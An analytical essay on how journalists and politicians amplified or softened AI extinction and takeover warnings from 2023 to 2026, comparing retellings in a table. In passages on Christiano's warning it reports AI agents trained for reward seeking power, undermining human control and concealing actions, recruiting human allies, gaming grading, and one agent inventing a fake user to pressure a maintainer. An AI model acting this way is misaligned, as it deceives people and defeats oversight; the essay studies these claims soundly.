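On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023), and goes on to name pandemics and nuclear war as risks of similar importance.

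The statement names extinction as the danger but gives no mechanism or probability, and the only response it proposes is to make the problem a priority. The lack of detail was deliberate. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, told the *New York Times* that a short statement could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and what to do about them.

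The phrase "extinction from AI" isn't strictly a takeover claim, since it could also cover a terrorist using AI to design a deadly virus. It left reporters to fill in how extinction would happen, and attenuation toward priors predicts that they would choose something familiar.

Roose quoted the whole statement, then explained that recent chatbots had raised fears of misinformation, propaganda and the loss of millions of white-collar jobs. He mentioned more powerful future systems only after that, and noted that researchers sometimes don't explain how those systems would cause a disaster. A reader could easily conclude that the signatories were worried mainly about propaganda and unemployment.

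The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* lists four scenarios: AI used as a weapon, misinformation, power concentrated in a few hands, and human dependence on AI. The first three are mostly about people misusing AI. But the BBC took all four from the Center for AI Safety's website, so the list isn't evidence that BBC reporters replaced takeover with something they already expected.

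Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, a piece for the business magazine *Entrepreneur*, repeated a list of dangers from Hendrycks that included bioweapons, misinformation and a dependence on AI so deep that nobody could switch it off. The list as Bova gave it didn't mention jobs, but Bova added an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 300 million of them, followed by the bank's reassurance that new occupations usually replace old ones.

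MPR News, by contrast, added the idea of AI taking control. Its article *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opens with the need for limits so that AI models "don't take control over humans or destroy the world". The statement it reports on mentions neither control nor power. The reporters may have known what many of the signatories believed, or they may have drawn on the story of machines that turn on their makers. The technology site AppleInsider clearly drew on that story when it illustrated its article with HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

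Several retellings also changed the comparison with nuclear war. The statement says that the risks deserve similar priority, which could be true even if extinction from AI were much less likely than nuclear war. USA Today's *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* turned this into a claim that AI could create "as high a risk" of killing off humankind. AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* went further, reporting that AI "will be as dangerous as" pandemics and nuclear war. The change began with the Center for AI Safety's own press release, whose headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

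Other retellings added nothing like this. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement in full, along with part of its preamble, which explains that the signatories wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, written for IT professionals, also quotes it in full. Only the word "bombshell" makes the headline more alarming than the statement.

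### What politicians did with the statement

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, retold the warning more calmly. According to the BBC, he told reporters that AI was discovering antibiotics and helping paralysed people to walk. He acknowledged that reports of existential risks would concern people, and said he wanted them "to be reassured" that the government was looking at the risks carefully. A head of government has a reason to sound in control regardless of how serious he privately thinks the danger is.

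Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full in a speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Before quoting it, she mentioned what AI could do for healthcare, productivity and the climate. She also added policy, which the statement lacks. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) treated her proposal for a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, as the main news and put the extinction warning second.

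The newspaper Malta Business Weekly then retold her speech in *Gen AI and the State of the Union speech*. In its version, the experts warn of "human and mass extinction, attributed to Gen AI" (generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes pictures). The danger "must" become a global priority, where the original wording was "should".

This retelling is more alarming than the original because "mass extinction" suggests that other species would die too. It is also more familiar, because the newspaper narrowed the signatories' warning about AI in general, including future systems, to a technology its readers had probably used.

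Retellers also leave things out. *Artificial Intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023), by the British charity CARE, has the same headline as the BBC's article and lists three of the BBC's four scenarios in the same order, omitting the concentration of power. If CARE worked from the BBC's list, it did what the language model in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments mostly did, which was to delete details without replacing them.

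### The book that people know by its title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. The comparison for this book is much more limited than for the other two warnings because it includes no press reviews and uses an essay in place of the book's text. Yudkowsky, Soares and several colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the essay independently of the book, but it argues for the same conclusion.

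Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, summarise the argument in five points:

1. AI progress won't stop at the level of human abilities.
2. Superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

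The danger is extinction. The second and third points describe how it would happen, and the fifth gives the response. Extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. That condition and the words "very likely" are the hedges.

The book's title retells this argument in six words. It keeps the danger, and readers can infer that nobody should build superhuman AI. It omits the mechanism, the words "very likely" and the condition about current methods. The subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, implies a mechanism without describing it. Yudkowsky and Soares, not journalists, put this most alarming version on the cover, or agreed to it.

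Many people have probably met the argument only through the book's cover, which gives the conclusion but not the reasons for it. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recall in their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

MIRI's essay also shows that an exact quotation can be used to support a stronger claim than the original. Bensinger and colleagues quote the 2023 extinction statement in full, then say in the next sentence that they expect human extinction if superintelligence comes from current methods. Signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to thinking extinction is likely, and many signatories may not think so. Readers may still conclude that the signatories agreed with MIRI.

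MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) spread by copying. It appeared first on the institute's site, and the version on the forum LessWrong has the same opening paragraphs. Copying keeps every step of an argument, but only people who read to the end see them all.

### "A high risk" within three years

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) transcribes the opening, in which Christiano introduced what he called his most important sentence and said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

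Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that human self-determination would end even if they didn't. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible, and called the risk exceptionally high even if governments intervened.

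Christiano (2026) gave his fullest written account of the mechanism two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and conceal what they have done. AI that automates AI research could also make systems far more capable within months. He estimated the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and described these numbers as subjective.

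Headline writers mostly skipped the sentence that Christiano considered most important and used a later remark, that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. In the *Newsweek* report *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) extended this claim from the audience to the reader. The article reduced the takeover claim to saying that AI "may try to take over", which is weaker than saying there is a high risk that it succeeds. A reader who saw only the headline might have thought "AI accident" meant a self-driving car crash.

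In a subheading, Wells wrote that AI "will probably kill most of us", which doesn't follow from the remark about accidents. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 25% from heart disease, 20% from cancer and 25% from everything else. AI is then the most likely cause of death, but there is a 70% chance that something else will kill them. Christiano may privately believe the stronger claim, but he didn't make it in the passages that Wells transcribed.

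A day after her first *Newsweek* article, Gibbs (2026) published a calmer one, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. It explained how an AI system might recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other, and why tests might not reveal what it would do after release. Gibbs also reported Christiano's proposal to stop training bigger models until developers have better ways to slow down. The article describes in some detail how a takeover could happen, but it barely explains why an AI system would attempt one.

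The business press did better on that question. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) wrote for *Forbes Australia* that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Her example was an AI agent that invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer. Readers of the article could have explained why an AI might try to deceive people, but not what Christiano meant by "high" or what he wanted anyone to do.

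BetaKit, a news site about Canadian start-ups, chose the least alarming headline, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. Nichols (2026) still quoted the takeover claim and explained what Christiano meant by it. The reason given for the danger was the speed of AI progress, which already interests investors and founders.

### What happened to the numbers

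Christiano gave several estimates within ten weeks, so people retelling his views could choose among them. In a podcast published on 16 November, he said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reduced this to a single figure in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

The original phrase allows a wider range. Even Christiano's September estimate of 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when measured by ratios, because 10 is 2.5 times 4 while 4 is four times 1. But "about 10%" may still be a fair reading. Constantin also reported that Christiano put the risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, which suggests he had a figure near 10% in mind for the less reckless case.

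In the podcast's title, Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) said that we could be 12 months away from AIs able to overthrow the government. Christiano gave this a one in three chance if nobody slows down. An AI system could have that ability without using it, so this figure can be much higher than the 10% for an actual takeover, and someone retelling the claims in a hurry could easily confuse the two.

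EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) shows that a headline can include a condition, though this one is slightly broader than Christiano's. He gave odds of about 50% assuming the fastest possible development, while the headline's only condition is that AI companies take no proactive steps.

### A quotation that changed speakers

The clearest case of amplification passed through three newsrooms in six days. On 12 November, Dellinger (2026) reported Christiano's remarks for the technology site Gizmodo in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*. He kept the condition on the coin flip and included the September estimates of 4% and 15%. He then quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who put the chance that AI would stop people from living normally within a year at "maybe 20%". Shlegeris said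 people could be dead, enslaved, or suffering from related disasters such as wars and the release of bioweapons.

On 16 November, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, cited Gizmodo but attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano and left out the examples of wars and bioweapons. Wilkins's first sentence also shortened the time frame for the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so" and called it the best odds we may get, whereas Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless path. A quotation two paragraphs later includes the correct condition.

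The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал retold Wilkins's article the next day in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026), which repeats the misattributed 20% and says in its headline that we could be enslaved or dead within a year. But it softens Wilkins's claim that AI accidents "will" become the most likely cause of death within months, saying only that they "may". It also explains misalignment as a mismatch between AI's goals and human values, which restores a small part of the mechanism that both earlier articles had left out.

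A negativity bias could explain why Wilkins misattributed the most frightening quotation to the most prominent speaker, but so could carelessness, since Dellinger had placed the two men's remarks close together. Reporters also made harmless mistakes about the same event. Field called the lectures inaugural, although Wells described them as the second annual series. Gibbs put the opening lecture on a Tuesday, but the organiser's page, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), lists dates starting on a Monday.

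Wilkins's changes to the speaker, the time frame and the condition all increased the alarm. If each change had been equally likely to raise or lower the alarm, all three would have raised it one time in eight by chance. That is weak evidence of a bias, especially because the article stood out for its errors.

Quotation preserved Christiano's argument better in another chain of three versions. The American outlet Business Insider reported his September statement, and the Chinese portal 凤凰网 retold that report in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). The Chinese article still explains that training AI agents for reward may lead them to seek power and hide what they have done. Its headline keeps the "may" in the claim that most people may die, but drops the condition that someone first builds superintelligence without better alignment.

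### The retellings compared

The extinction statement gives no mechanism, so for its retellings the last column shows what each one supplied instead. "Quoted accurately" means the retelling includes words from the original and credits them to the right people.

| Retelling | Alarm in headline | Alarm in body | Quoted accurately? | How the danger would arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction statement** | | | | |
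| Roose (general newspaper) | Equal | Equal | Yes | Misinformation and job loss |
| BBC (general news) | Equal | Weaker | Yes | Mostly misuse |
| MPR News (public radio) | Equal | Stronger | Yes | Takeover, added by the reporters |
| Bova (business press) | Stronger | Equal | Yes | Misuse and loss of control, then job loss |
| InformationWeek (technology press) | Stronger | Equal in the opening | Yes | Nothing in the opening |
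| Sunak (politician) | None | Weaker | No | Nothing |
| von der Leyen (politician) | None | Equal | Yes | Nothing |
| Malta Business Weekly (business press) | Weaker | Stronger | No | Nothing, but AI becomes generative AI |
| **Yudkowsky and Soares's argument** | | | | |
| The book's title, held up in Congress | Stronger | None | No | Dropped |
| **Christiano's warning** | | | | |
| Field (business press) | Equal | Equal | Yes | Survives |
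| Nichols (start-up press) | Weaker | Equal | Yes | Partly survives: fast progress |
| Gibbs, 11 November (general news) | Stronger | Equal | Yes | Dropped |
| Gibbs, 12 November (general news) | Weaker | Equal | Yes | Partly survives: how, but not why |
| Dellinger (technology press) | Equal | Equal | Yes | Dropped |
| Wilkins (technology press) | Stronger | Stronger | Partly | Dropped |
| 24 Канал (general news) | Stronger | Stronger | Partly | A fragment survives |

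Of the 13 articles in the table, five had headlines more alarming than the original, five had headlines about as alarming, and three had calmer ones. In eight articles, the text below the headline was about as alarming as the original. So amplification was more common in headlines than in the text, but most headlines were no more alarming than the original.

Job loss appears only in retellings of the extinction statement. None of the articles about Christiano turned his warning into one about jobs or misuse. They either kept some of the mechanism he described or left it out.

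### Editors, space and other explanations

Lack of space doesn't seem to explain why headlines lose conditions. The full EconoTimes headline, which keeps its condition, has 15 words, only one more than the headline above Wilkins's article. Lack of space better explains why headlines leave out the mechanism, since an account of reward training wouldn't fit in one, but it can't explain why articles of several hundred words also omit the mechanism.

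At many outlets, reporters write the articles and editors write the headlines. Because editors want people to click, they could put alarming headlines above accurate text even if neither they nor the reporters had any bias in what they remember. However, an editor who only wanted the most frightening headline wouldn't have chosen the one on Nichols' article. Editors also want something new. Gibbs' second headline may be calmer because *Newsweek* had already used the remark about death, or because her article covered later lectures with different material.

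People who issue warnings have incentives too. Dellinger points out that some of the researchers work for nonprofits that need to raise money, and urgent warnings help with that. If the researchers choose the most frightening words they can, retellers can't make the warnings much more alarming.

At least two things could also explain why job loss appeared in 2023 but not in 2026. First, Christiano named and defined takeover, while the extinction statement left the mechanism open, and the models of retelling predict that clear messages keep their subject longer. Second, takeover had become a more familiar idea by the time he spoke, as the September 2026 polls suggest. Separating these explanations would take coverage of a vague warning from 2026 or a clear one from 2023, because the existing comparison has only a vague warning from 2023 and a clear one from 2026.

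Finally, some retellers replace takeover with another danger because they disagree with the takeover claim. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) described several warnings from September 2026, including a researcher's estimate that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, but wrote that he was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. If one of his readers later mentions only the danger from people, the takeover claim will have become a misuse claim without anyone misunderstanding it.
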